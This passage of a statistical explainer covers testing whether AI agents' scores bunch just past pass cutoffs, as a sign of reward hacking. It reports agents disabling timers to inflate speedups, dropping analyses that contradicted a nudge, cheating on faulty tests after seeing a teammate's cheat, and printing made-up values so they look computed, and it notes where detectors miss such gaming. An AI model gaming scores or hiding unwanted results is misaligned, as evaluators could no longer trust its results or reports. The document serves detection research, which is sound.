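has about a 98% chance of passing. The extra 2σ is a safety margin. The next table returns to the 20 runs that moved in the running example, with 80 runs expected in each window if none had moved. It assumes that all 20 would have scored between 1.9 and 2.0 and now aim for the safety margin. The last column is the z-score from the two-count comparison.

| Timer noise (σ) | Speedup aimed for | Expected runs, 1.9 to 2.0 | Expected runs, 2.0 to 2.1 | z-score |
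|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just past 2.0 | 60 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 2.04 | 60.5 | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 60.5 | 89.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 60.4 | 82.7 | 1.9 |

With noise of 0.10, most of the moved runs score between 2.1 and 2.3, and the comparison at the cutoff is no longer significant. These runs form a low hump above the cutoff, and a bunching estimator could still count them if its excluded window were wide enough. Even with noise of 0.02, the final timing turns the jump at 2.0 into a steep slope, so a test that uses too narrow a range of scores around the cutoff would detect less bunching than the table suggests.

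The agent's own timings are noisy too. If it relies on a single reading with the same σ, the difference between that reading and the final one has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the safety margin has to be about 40% larger.

The margin an agent leaves should also depend on how much work it takes to get. An agent that makes real improvements has to work for every extra hundredth of speedup, so it may accept some risk of failing. If an agent has disabled the timer, it can get a speedup of 5 as easily as 2.04, and the larger margin protects it from noise. This may be one reason why tampered scores tend to be so far past the target.

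The evaluator partly controls the noise. *CUDA-L1* reports that running times varied significantly even for identical code, and more so on shared chips. Its evaluation gave each candidate exclusive use of a chip for 30 minutes, divided the timings into seven groups and took the median of the group averages. Such careful measurement makes a cutoff easier for an agent to aim at, but it also keeps the resulting bunch of scores narrow and close to the cutoff, where a test can find it.

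## Has bunching been found in the outputs of AI systems?

On March 27, 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham reported signs of p-hacking in research papers written by AI agents, because their results bunched just past the significance threshold. He withdrew the claim three days later, after finding that rounding had caused the bunching. A few AI benchmarks publish enough about their scores for a rough check. Those scores show no clear bunching, but the published figures are too coarse to rule it out.

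### Economics papers by AI agents

The papers come from a project that tests whether AI can automate the evaluation of government policies. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 comes up with a research question, downloads real data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and revises it after feedback. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the papers and check the code, and no model judges its own work.

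Cunningham collected all 651 papers and had an OpenAI model classify their methods, tables and figures. According to his summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, he mainly wanted to learn how the agents think people present this kind of research. The check for p-hacking was one part of the analysis.

Papers that no journal has selected are useful for this check, because journals' preference for significant results can produce a surplus by itself. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found significant bunching in initial submissions to a journal, so peer review can't explain all of the bunching in published work. A real surplus in the APE papers would likewise have suggested that the agents, or the models whose feedback they followed, had caused it.

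Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, which summarises Cunningham's newsletter, explains that the problem arose because he had calculated each t-statistic by dividing a rounded coefficient (the estimated effect) by its rounded standard error. The invented results below show how this can create bunching.

| Coefficient | Standard error | True t-statistic | Figures rounded to two decimals | t-statistic from rounded figures |
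|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.14 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.019 | 0.010 | 1.90 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.024 | 0.006 | 4.00 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 |

All three results appear to have a t-statistic of exactly 2, just past the cutoff of 1.96, although the first two aren't significant. The problem is worst when the numbers are small. If the first paper had used percentage points and printed 1.60 and 1.40, the division would have given the correct 1.14.

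When Cunningham dropped every t-statistic of exactly 2, his bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 would mean no surplus. This correction may go slightly too far, because it removes results only from the significant side, and some of them probably did have true values just past 1.96. Rerunning the agents' analysis scripts would be a cleaner check, because it would recover the unrounded figures.

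Even an accurate ratio of 1.02 wouldn't rule out p-hacking. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, compares two bodies of research in which p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. The results bunch only in the one where the p-hacking is slow, meaning each new analysis changes the p-value only a little.

In another experiment, Cunningham had AI agents produce 15 estimates from one Brazilian dataset, using the same statistical method in five software packages. The agents agreed on the main design choices but not on which background variables to control for, and one estimate was about 11 times another. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.442 and an average standard error of 0.185. At that standard error, a change of one standard deviation would move a t-statistic by about 2.4, for example from 1.0 to 3.4. An agent that searched among analyses like these might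 therefore leave little bunching just past 1.96.

### Agents steered towards a conclusion

In April 2026 Cunningham described an experiment in which agents did search for a result. He gave 300 Claude agents data on minimum wages and asked them to estimate the effect on employment. Some prompts nudged the agents towards a negative effect, some towards no effect, and some were placebos.

According to Personal Learnings, agents nudged towards a negative effect switched to a different regression method, extended the period to include federal minimum wage increases, and measured the size of each increase instead of just whether one had happened. Their estimates became more negative, and they stated them more confidently.

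The agents dropped analyses that contradicted the nudge, and the finished work didn't mention them. Cunningham found them in the session logs. He explains in *Claude Code 50* that Claude Code keeps a file of everything it did in a project, including work it abandoned.

The nudge gave the agents a direction but no cutoff. Keeping whichever analysis gives the most negative estimate is closer to best-of-n selection than to threshold search, so the distribution of results need not jump at any threshold. Agents could also change only their written conclusions and not the estimates, which no test of the t-statistics would detect.

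A July 2026 study found that assigning different personas to AI agents was enough to make them draw different and often opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with the personas' beliefs. This happened in four high-stakes fields. Forty-two teams of human researchers had also analysed one of the datasets, which was about immigration. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. An independent AI review passed 86% of the agents' analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

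The same researchers propose a measure of selective reporting, the m-value, that doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a plausible analysis of the data would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents try many plausible analyses. If 30 out of 1,000 analyses gave a result that extreme, the m-value would be 0.03.

In the immigration study with human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. If the teams had picked plausible analyses at random, only about 5% would have fallen there. This comparison depends on the agents trying the same range of analyses that a careful researcher would consider. If the agents miss some reasonable analyses, an honest result could look extreme.

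### Scores on everyday tasks

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a backpack under $75. A judge model scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of these scores becomes a percentage. A run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3.

To test how much their results depended on the 85% cutoff, Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rates at five cutoffs for 19 agents (each a combination of a model, its software and a reasoning setting). The pass rate was 53.86% at a cutoff of 75%, 44.09% at 80%, 31.72% at 85%, 18.39% at 90% and 7.38% at 95%. Multiplying the difference between two neighboring pass rates by the total of 1,463 runs gives the number of runs that scored between those cutoffs.

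| Overall score | Runs with no part below 3 |
|---|---|
| 75% up to, but not including, 80% | 143 |
| 80% up to, but not including, 85% | 181 |
| 85% up to, but not including, 90% | 195 |
| 90% up to, but not including, 95% | 161 |
| 95% to 100% | 108 |

The counts rise and fall smoothly. The band just above the cutoff holds 14 more runs than the band just below it, a difference with a z-score of only 0.7. A quadratic through the other three bands predicts about 179 runs just below the cutoff and 185 just above it. The actual count above is 195, a surplus of about 10 runs, and the standard error of that count is about 14.

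However, bands this wide can't show whether scores bunch at 85%. Suppose 17 runs had moved from just under 85% to just over it. The counts below and above 85% would originally have been 198 and 178, which fit between the neighboring counts of 143 and 161 about as naturally as the observed 181 and 195. With bands one percentage point wide, the same 17 runs might leave a visible gap at 84% and a pile at 85%.

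Narrower bands would be hard to interpret too. The tasks have 4.3 marked parts on average. If a task had four equally weighted parts, the total would be out of 20, and the only possible scores near the cutoff would be 80%, 85% and 90%. An honest run with 17 marks would land exactly on the cutoff. The judge's marks also vary. When Huang and colleagues had it mark the same 50 runs five times each, a run's score typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points.

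Pooling 19 agents could hide bunching by one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the most uneven split, with 4 runs in the band below the cutoff and 15 in the band above. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Because we picked the most extreme of the 19 agents, the Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% significance limit to about 0.26%, so the split is weak evidence of bunching.

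The agents also had little opportunity to aim for 85%. Each received the user's request and a description of the format for submitting its result. The benchmark recorded one completed run per task, and agents did not get a score back and try again. The judge model also had little opportunity to lift runs to the cutoff, because it marked each part separately and a formula combined the marks. New York's teachers, by contrast, could see that an exam paper had narrowly failed. A smooth distribution on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do if they knew the cutoff and could check their scores.

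### Feedback on each attempt

*STARGAZER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about finding planets, gave agents more opportunity to respond to a cutoff. Agents received measurements of how a star moves towards and away from Earth, and had to work out which planets were causing the motion. They could submit 3, 5 or 10 answers, depending on the task's difficulty. After each answer they learned which criteria it had passed, sometimes with hints, and only the best answer counted.

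One criterion is a match score of at least 0.80, calculated as

match score = average of e^(−d) − 0.25 × (error in the number of planets)

Here d measures how far a submitted planet's orbit and signal are from those of the true planet it matches. The average covers only matched planets. With a single planet and no error in the count, a score of 0.80 requires d to be about 0.22 or less.

The match scores have two peaks, and 14% of submissions fall between 0.72 and 0.88, within 10% of the 0.80 cutoff. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the exact cutoff matters little, and moving it by 10% in either direction changes pass rates by at most 5 percentage points. But the region near the cutoff isn't especially empty, since scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would put 16% there. Testing for bunching would require knowing how many of the 14% fall on each side of 0.80, and how many lie very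 close to it.

The scoring formula could produce an uneven split without any gaming. If a star has two planets and an agent finds one perfectly but misses the other, it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Such near misses would add to the density just below the cutoff and could hide a shortfall there that a bunching test is meant to detect.

If the scores did jump at 0.80, threshold search could explain the jump. But this benchmark invites agents to revise failed answers, and a scientist would also revise a model that didn't fit. Some agents revise poorly. In one run, GPT-5-mini submitted ten answers to a problem with three planets, and the last eight were nearly identical, with a match score close to zero.

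A second criterion limits the average gap between the agent's curve and the measurements to 1.5 times the typical measurement error. Agents can calculate this gap before submitting, which makes it an easier target than the match score. But fitting software minimizes the gap instead of stopping at 1.5. In a successful run that Liu and colleagues describe step by step, GPT-5.2 reached 1.07. If most agents work this way, their scores will gather near 1 whether or not they know the cutoff.

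In their published checks, both benchmarks' research teams moved the cutoff to see whether the rankings of models would change, not to detect reward hacking. Another researcher with the individual scores could run a density-discontinuity test that allows for discrete scores on the same data.

### A reward for length

A model's training can also include a cutoff. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and explain their reasoning. One of several rewards was 1 if the response's length in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) fell between two limits, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the response's content, so a model could earn it by padding a short response.

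Suppose the lower limit is 200 tokens and the model writes four responses to one question. One response has 199 tokens and the others have 201, 250 and 300, all below the upper limit. Their length rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.75. The training method subtracts this average, so if the other rewards are equal, the short response gets −0.75 and each of the others gets +0.25, whether it has 201 tokens or 300. Training then makes the short response less likely and the longer ones more likely.

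This reward creates a notch at each limit, but response lengths may not bunch there. A model's responses vary in length, and if they averaged 200 tokens, roughly half would be too short. Training would therefore favour longer responses, much as timing noise gives a coding agent a reason to leave a safety margin. Padding could be common even if few responses were just over 200 tokens. To detect it, a researcher could train a second model without the length reward and compare the two models' full length distributions. If the first model wrote longer responses, someone would still have to read them to see whether the extra text was useful.

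### Runs labelled as gamed

To find out whether a bunching test detects reward hacking, researchers need scores from runs they already know to be gamed or honest. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to label such runs. It audits five AI agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The benchmark's grading scripts score each run, and two cutoffs divide the scores into pass, partial and fail.

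The audit uses the correct answer, which the agent never saw, to find the important values in the agent's output. It then checks whether each value came from a command the agent ran, from the files or prompt it received, or from text it typed by hand. If the source is still unclear, a model judge reviews the evidence and votes three times, and the audit labels the run as gamed only if at least two votes go against the agent. A hand-typed value is acceptable if the task allows a direct answer.

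All five agents had some passing runs with no traceable computation behind them, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. Of the 84 recorded passes, only 19 met all the audit's requirements. The other 65 weren't all reward hacks, because a pass could also fail the audit for other reasons, such as the grader giving a different result when Sediqin and colleagues reran it, or the agent getting a different verdict on another attempt. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed score band across five attempts.

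A researcher with the score and label for each run could compare the scores of gamed and honest runs. If gamed runs bunched just past the pass mark and honest ones didn't, that would be direct evidence that bunching can reveal reward hacking. But with 84 passes from five agents, few scores would be close to the pass mark.

Like hard-coding, the gaming this audit detects may produce scores far above the pass mark, because a copied correct answer can get full credit. The audit can miss a made-up value if the agent writes a script that prints it, because the value then looks computed. A comparison based on the audit's labels would count such runs as honest, which could make gamed and honest scores look more alike than they are.

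## How many outputs does a test need?

A test can miss real gaming. Its power is the probability that it detects gaming of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. When a test compares two counts, a short formula relates its power to the number of runs.

### A formula for power

Suppose we expect m runs in each of the two windows beside the cutoff, and gaming moves k runs from the lower window to the upper one. The lower window then holds about m − k runs and the upper one about m + k, so the counts differ by 2k. Chance alone makes each count vary by about √m, and the difference between them by about √(2m). The expected z-score is therefore

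z = 2k / √(2m)

In the running example, m is 80 and k is 20, which gives 40 / 12.6, or 3.2, as before.

The z-score from a real dataset will fall above or below the expected one, with a standard deviation of about 1. If the expected z-score were exactly 1.96, the test would detect the gaming only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the expected z-score has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. Setting z to 2.80 and solving for k gives

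k ≈ 2√m

The table applies this to the code-optimisation task, where each window would hold 4% of all runs if no agent responded to the cutoff.

| All runs | Runs expected per window (m) | Moved runs needed for 80% power (k) | Share of would-be near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 18 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 800 | 56 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 8,000 | 177 | 2% |

Collecting ten times as many runs reduces the smallest detectable share of gamed runs by a factor of only about three. Power also drops quickly as gaming gets rarer. With 2,000 runs, the test would detect gaming 89% of the time if 20 runs were moved past the threshold, but only 35% of the time if 10 were.

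These figures are optimistic because comparing two counts assumes a flat density. McCrary's test allows for a slope, but at the same bandwidth it needs 4.8 times as many runs to be equally precise. With 2,000 runs and a bandwidth of 0.1, it would reach 80% power only if about half of the near misses had moved. The required sample size also depends on the weighting. Imai and Okamoto calculate that the common weighting functions need a sample about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large to estimate the density as accurately as their fading weights do.

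### Why most of the runs don't count

Only 160 of the 2,000 runs enter the formula. A run that scores 1.2 or 9.0 provides no evidence about whether agents raise near misses to the passing score of 2.0, so adding a thousand more like it would not increase the test's power.

Widening the windows to include more runs can weaken the test. Suppose the 20 moved runs all started and finished within 0.1 of the cutoff. If each window were 0.5 wide and the density were flat, m would be 400 and the expected z-score would fall from 3.2 to 1.4, because the windows would contain five times as many runs but no more moved ones.

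A large dataset can therefore hold almost no usable evidence. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* covers 291 estimates of how far pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The median sample was 50,000 pupils, so most estimates were far from the significance threshold, and the median absolute z-statistic was 11. Only three estimates fell within 0.10 of the threshold at −1.96, one on the significant side and two on the other. Even if all three had been on the significant side, the bunching would not have been statistically significant, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Widening the window to 0.50 raised the count only to 18.

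An evaluator would have the same problem with a task so easy that nearly every program runs at least five times as fast. The remedy is to use tasks where many honest runs score close to the cutoff.

### Power in simulated research

Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, measured how often several tests detect p-hacking in simulated data known to contain it. Each simulated dataset had 5,000 p-values. In the main comparison, half of the researchers p-hacked and every true effect was zero. Each test's power is the share of 5,000 simulated datasets in which it flagged p-hacking. The tests used only p-values up to 0.15, which excluded about 85% of the honest results, because honest p-values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 when there is no true effect.

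In one version of threshold search, a researcher has three control variables (background factors that the analysis can adjust for). The researcher starts with all three and reports the result if the p-value is 0.05 or less. Otherwise the researcher tries every pair, then each variable alone, and stops at the first stage that produces a significant result. Under best-of-n selection, the researcher tries every combination and reports the smallest p-value.

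The other designs work similarly. Researchers vary the instruments (outside sources of variation used to estimate a causal effect), the number of past periods the standard error allows for, or how the standard error groups related data.

The table compares three tests. The binomial test checks whether, of two narrow bins just below 0.05, the one nearer 0.05 holds more p-values. The jump test is the density-discontinuity test of Cattaneo and colleagues. The combined test checks several things that must be true of p-values when there is no p-hacking, including how quickly their density falls and how high it can be. In the last two columns, journals publish every significant result but only 10% of the others.

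| What researchers vary | Strategy | Binomial | Jump | Combined | Jump, selective publication | Combined, selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | Threshold search | 8% | 26% | 70% | >99% | >99% |
| Control variables | Best-of-n | 3% | 5% | 5% | 95% | >99% |
| Instruments | Threshold search | 7% | 19% | 95% | >99% | >99% |
| Instruments | Best-of-n | 5% | 4% | 14% | 97% | >99% |
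| Past periods | Threshold search | 22% | 15% | 22% | >99% | >99% |
| Past periods | Best-of-n | 3% | 4% | 8% | 92% | >99% |
| Grouping | Threshold search | 9% | 24% | 22% | >99% | >99% |
| Grouping | Best-of-n | 4% | 5% | 4% | 91% | >99% |

Without selective publication, the jump test detected threshold search at most 26% of the time, even though half the researchers used it. The test had no power against best-of-n selection, where its detection rates of 4% to 5% were just false alarms. The binomial test did best when researchers varied the number of past periods. Changing that number shifts the p-value only slightly, so the gamed results pile up just below 0.05.

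The combined test did much better in two of the designs, but it relies on the known shape of honest p-values. For speedups, the jump test's figures better indicate what an evaluator could expect.

When the chance of publication dropped sharply at a p-value of 0.05, selective publication raised the jump test's power to at least 91%. This held even against best-of-n selection, which leaves no jump of its own, because the journals' selection created one. Elliott and colleagues conclude that when even the best tests have little power against p-hacking, an alarm is probably due to publication bias. When the chance of publication fell gradually with the p-value, selective publication lowered the jump test's power against the search over control variables from 26% to 17%. The combined test raised an alarm in every dataset.

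Power against threshold search was low partly because the simulated researchers rarely succeeded. In the two-try search described earlier, the density is f(1 + F) just past the threshold and 2Ff just short of it, where F is the chance that a single try fails. If F is 95%, these densities are 1.95f and 1.90f, a difference of less than 3%. Using the power formula with k as half the difference between the two expected counts, detecting the jump 80% of the time would take about 23,000 results in each window, even if every researcher were gaming. If F is 50%, the densities are 1.5f and 1.0f, and about 100 results per window would be enough.

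The researchers in the simulations reused the same data, so their tries were correlated and left a larger jump than in this example. But the example shows why an evaluator should avoid tasks that agents almost never or almost always pass.

### A limit that applies to every test

With more data, a test can detect gaming by a smaller share of researchers or agents, but Faridani proved a limit on how fast that share can shrink. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of results n grows, the power of any valid test falls to its false-alarm rate. A test is valid here if its false-alarm rate stays at or below the intended 5% for all honest distributions close to the true one.

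For example, the gamed share might fall from 10% of 1,000 results to 1% of 100,000. The number of gamed results would rise from 100 to 1,000, but if the share kept falling at this rate as results were added, no valid test would end up doing better than chance.

A small amount of gaming changes the histogram in almost the same way as a slight change in the true effects, so some honest distribution is always close enough to the gamed one that sampling noise hides the difference.

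The two-count formula, in which a share of 2/√m always gives 80% power, does not contradict this, because it assumes that the honest density is flat across a window of fixed width. When the density slopes, a test stays valid only if its window narrows as the data grow, so the number of runs inside the window grows more slowly than the total.

Faridani's proof covers independent t-statistics, one per article, with normal errors of known size. The true effects must be able to take any value within some range, not just a few separate values. The result concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so we can't use it to work out whether a test could detect gaming in 10% of 1,000 particular results. It also doesn't apply when the gamed share stays fixed as n grows. For example, if 5% of results are always gamed in a detectable way, Faridani's projection test will eventually detect the gaming.

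The proof does not cover speedups, but an evaluator knows less about honest speedups than a statistician knows about honest t-statistics, so there is little reason to expect rare gaming to be easier to find in speedups.

### Runs that are not independent

The power formula assumes that runs are independent, but success and cheating may be correlated among agents that attempt the same task or read each other's work.

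Vaid found very strong effects of this kind in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work there. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

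Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the correlation ρ between two members of the same group. Suppose half of the teams have an accepted cheat in their record and half have only honest work. The average cheating rate is then 49%, and each team's rate is 45 percentage points above or below it. The correlation is the variance between teams divided by the total variance:

ρ = 0.45² / (0.49 × 0.51) ≈ 0.81

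A standard correction for groups of equal size g is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (g − 1)ρ

The number of runs divided by the design effect is the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. The corrected z-score is the original z-score divided by the square root of the design effect. The table applies this to the 160 runs near the cutoff in the running example, assuming they came from teams of 4 or 16, the sizes in one of Vaid's experiments.

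| Teams | Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (160 separate agents) | 0 | 1 | 160 | 3.2 |
| 40 teams of 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 40 teams of 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 47 | 1.7 |
| 10 teams of 16 | 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 10 teams of 16 | 0.8 | 13 | 12 | 0.9 |

For a bunching test, the relevant correlation is between the sides of the cutoff on which runs land. It could be lower than the correlation in cheating, because honest runs also land near the cutoff. It can also be high without any cheating. If a team shares one honest program that scores 2.03, all of its runs may land in the upper window, and a test that doesn't correct for this correlation could falsely detect a jump.

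Agents that never communicate can still make nearly the same choices if they receive the same input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), all nine agents in a group saw the same random number. With the model Sol, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to option A, and the other seven groups each sent it at most two. The 216 agents in these 24 groups provided little more information than 24 independent agents would have.

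Adding agents to existing teams soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent runs can't exceed the number of teams divided by the within-team correlation, ρ. Ten teams with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to at most 50 independent runs, however large the teams are. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually add teams and tasks instead of repeats.

The boundaries between groups are sometimes unclear. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because cheating can spread between neighbours through a whole network, the cautious choice is to count each network as one unit. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbouring agents had neighbours in common. Vaid notes that the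 experiment had little power to detect this difference, even with 2,292 live agents.

Repeated attempts at the same problem may also be correlated, which reduces the effective sample size. Most of Vaid's conditions had 84 agents, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. If that correlation were 0.2, the 84 agents would provide as much information as 42 independent ones. Vaid compared the conditions within each problem so that problems where cheating was more common would not distort the result.

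### What a non-significant result means

Researchers often treat a non-significant density test as evidence that nobody manipulated the scores. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) states that failing to find a jump "offers evidence supporting the validity" of a study. The strength of this evidence depends on the test's power. With 2,000 runs, an evaluator would fail to detect 10 runs moved past the threshold about two-thirds of the time.

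Hartman (2020), in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, argues that the usual test puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The usual test assumes there is no jump, so a researcher who hopes to find none benefits from having little data. An equivalence test instead assumes the jump is large enough to matter, and rejects that assumption only if the data are precise enough to show otherwise.

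Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, builds an equivalence test from McCrary's estimate θ, the logarithm of the ratio between the densities on the two sides. It has three steps:

1. Choose ε, the largest ratio that would be too small to matter.
2. Calculate the interval from θ − 1.645 × SE to θ + 1.645 × SE.
3. Conclude that any jump is negligible only if the whole interval lies between −ln ε and ln ε.

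Suppose another model's runs split almost evenly, with 78 in the lower window and 82 in the upper one, and the density is flat on each side. With a bandwidth of 0.1, θ is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.35, so there is no significant jump. But the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.62, so the density just above the cutoff could be from 0.59 to 1.86 times the density just below it. At the upper end, gaming would have moved about 24 of the 80 near misses, or 30%. An evaluator who reported only "no significant bunching" would leave out that possibility.

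The choice of ε is a judgement, and a generous limit makes the test easy to pass. Hartman therefore recommends reporting the interval itself, so that readers can apply their own limit. Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts what ratio they would consider negligible in the setting under study. For a grader, it helps to translate the ratio into moved runs:

k / m = (ε − 1) / (ε + 1)

A ratio of 1.5 may sound modest, but it would mean that a fifth of the near misses had moved.

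Many published studies can't rule out a jump even that large. Fitzgerald ran 45 tests on data from 36 publications that used regression discontinuity. More than 44% of the tests could not rule out that the density rose by at least 50% or fell by at least a third at the cutoff. To get this failure rate below 5%, a researcher would have to treat a 350% rise as negligible.

Clearing a model can take more data than catching one. Suppose a model doesn't game at all, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that any jump is smaller than ε. With McCrary's standard error, the number of runs needed in each window is about

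m = 9.6 × (2.93 / ln ε)²

For a limit of 1.5, m is about 500, which would take 12,500 runs in the running example. For a limit of 1.1, which corresponds to moving about 5% of near misses, m is about 9,000, which would take about 226,000 runs. If the runs come in groups, these numbers have to be multiplied by the design effect. A later version of Fitzgerald's paper adds bootstrap methods that allow for such groups when calculating the interval.

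Very large datasets create the opposite problem, because even a trivial jump becomes statistically significant. With 800,000 runs expected in each window, moving 0.3% of near misses past the threshold would give a z-score of 3.8 in the two-count comparison. The interval would show that the jump was real but tiny.

Even a narrow interval around zero doesn't rule out gaming that leaves no jump, such as best-of-n selection.

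## What makes scores bunch when nothing is being gamed?

A density test can raise an alarm even when no model has gamed anything. Some false alarms are due to chance, and a steep slope in the score distribution can cause others in tests that simply compare two counts, such as the caliper test. Most of the rest come from real features of the scores, such as a judge's habit of giving round numbers. Collecting more runs makes this last kind of false alarm more likely, because it makes those features easier to detect.

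### Judges that favour certain numbers

Judge models give some scores far more often than others, which is a form of heaping. In *CBEval*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5. Across several datasets, the most common grade was always 65. The models, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are now old. If an evaluator had set the pass mark at 65, as New York did, the histogram would have looked much like the one that teachers produced by raising scores that fell just short.

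Suppose ten essays deserve each mark from 1 to 100, and the judge rounds every mark to the nearest multiple of 5. The 50 essays that deserve 63 to 67 all get 65, and no essay gets 62, 63 or 64. If the pass mark is 65, comparing the three marks on each side gives no essays below and 50 above. Comparing five marks on each side (60 to 64 and 65 to 69) gives 50 and 50, because each window now contains one multiple of 5. Making the windows as wide as the gap between rounded marks therefore removes the false jump, but only if the judge rounds to 60 as readily as to 65.

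Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a more extreme case. They had 26 models mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, gave 3.5 nine times and 7.5 six times. Its justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it had engaged with the answers but barely used the scale. Across 150 answers, it gave only these two scores and a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. Three larger models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, none of them current) each used six to eight different scores on the same 15 answers.

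With a pass mark of 7.5, Haiku's scores would jump at the cutoff, with none between 3.5 and 7.5. The marking scheme alone could also have caused a smaller jump. It allowed 5 to 6 for a correct answer with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, so a judge who followed it could never give 6.5, and a pass mark of 7 would have a gap just below it.

Heaps can also form at one end of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models, all now old, rated responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings piled up near the maximum, with frequent ties. Other judges rarely give high ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares five judges with human labels on essays. Of the human ratings, 36.3% were at levels 4 and 5, but no judge gave more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait at those levels. *Auditing Multimodal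 LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges compressed their scores towards the centre. An evaluator therefore has to plot each judge's scores to find its heaps.

One check is to have the judge mark the same outputs on a different scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the numbers on the scale lowered one benchmark's normalised score by 7.5 points, and that tasks requiring judgement were more sensitive to the change than tasks with checkable answers. On a scale from 0 to 70, a pass mark of 65% is 45.5, while scores of 45 and 50 are 64% and 71%. A bunch caused by the judge's tendency to give multiples of 5 would therefore move off the cutoff, whereas one caused by many outputs being of similar quality should stay at roughly the same percentage.

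Another remedy is to use all the probabilities a judge model assigns to the possible scores. Evaluators usually record only the most likely score, but *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes recording the average weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one essay a 30% chance of 60, a 50% chance of 65 and a 20% chance of 70, and gives another essay chances of 15%, 50% and 35% for the same scores. Both essays would usually be recorded as 65, but their averages are 64.5 and 66. Averaging won't help if the judge puts nearly all its probability on one favoured number.

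An evaluator without access to the probabilities can repeat the marking and average the results. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, ran judges 64 times on each solution to a research-level mathematics problem, with marks in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Averaging 64 marks gives a scale with steps of 1/64 of a point.

### Scores with few possible values

A task graded by 20 unit tests has only 21 possible scores, and the nearest failing score is one unit test below the pass mark. When the bandwidth of a density-discontinuity test is narrow enough to include only one score on each side of the pass mark, the method can't distinguish a jump in the density from a slope.

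Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, proposed a test for discrete scores that uses the counts directly. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, the test uses only the runs that scored 15, 16 or 17. If the three counts would lie on a straight line without gaming, the middle one would be the average of its neighbours, so each of these runs would have a one-in-three chance of scoring exactly 16, however steep the line is.

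Suppose each of the three scores would have 80 runs without gaming, and gaming moves 20 runs from 15 to 16. The counts become 60, 100 and 80. The expected count at 16 is a third of the 240 runs, or 80, with a standard deviation of √(240 × ⅓ × ⅔), or 7.3. The observed count of 100 is 2.7 standard deviations higher, so the test finds manipulation.

Honest counts may follow a curve instead of a line, so the evaluator chooses a smoothness bound, K. It is the largest fraction by which the honest count at the cutoff could differ from the average of its neighbours. The R code in *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable* then allows the chance of landing on the cutoff to lie anywhere between

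(1 − K) / (3 − K) and (1 + K) / (3 + K)

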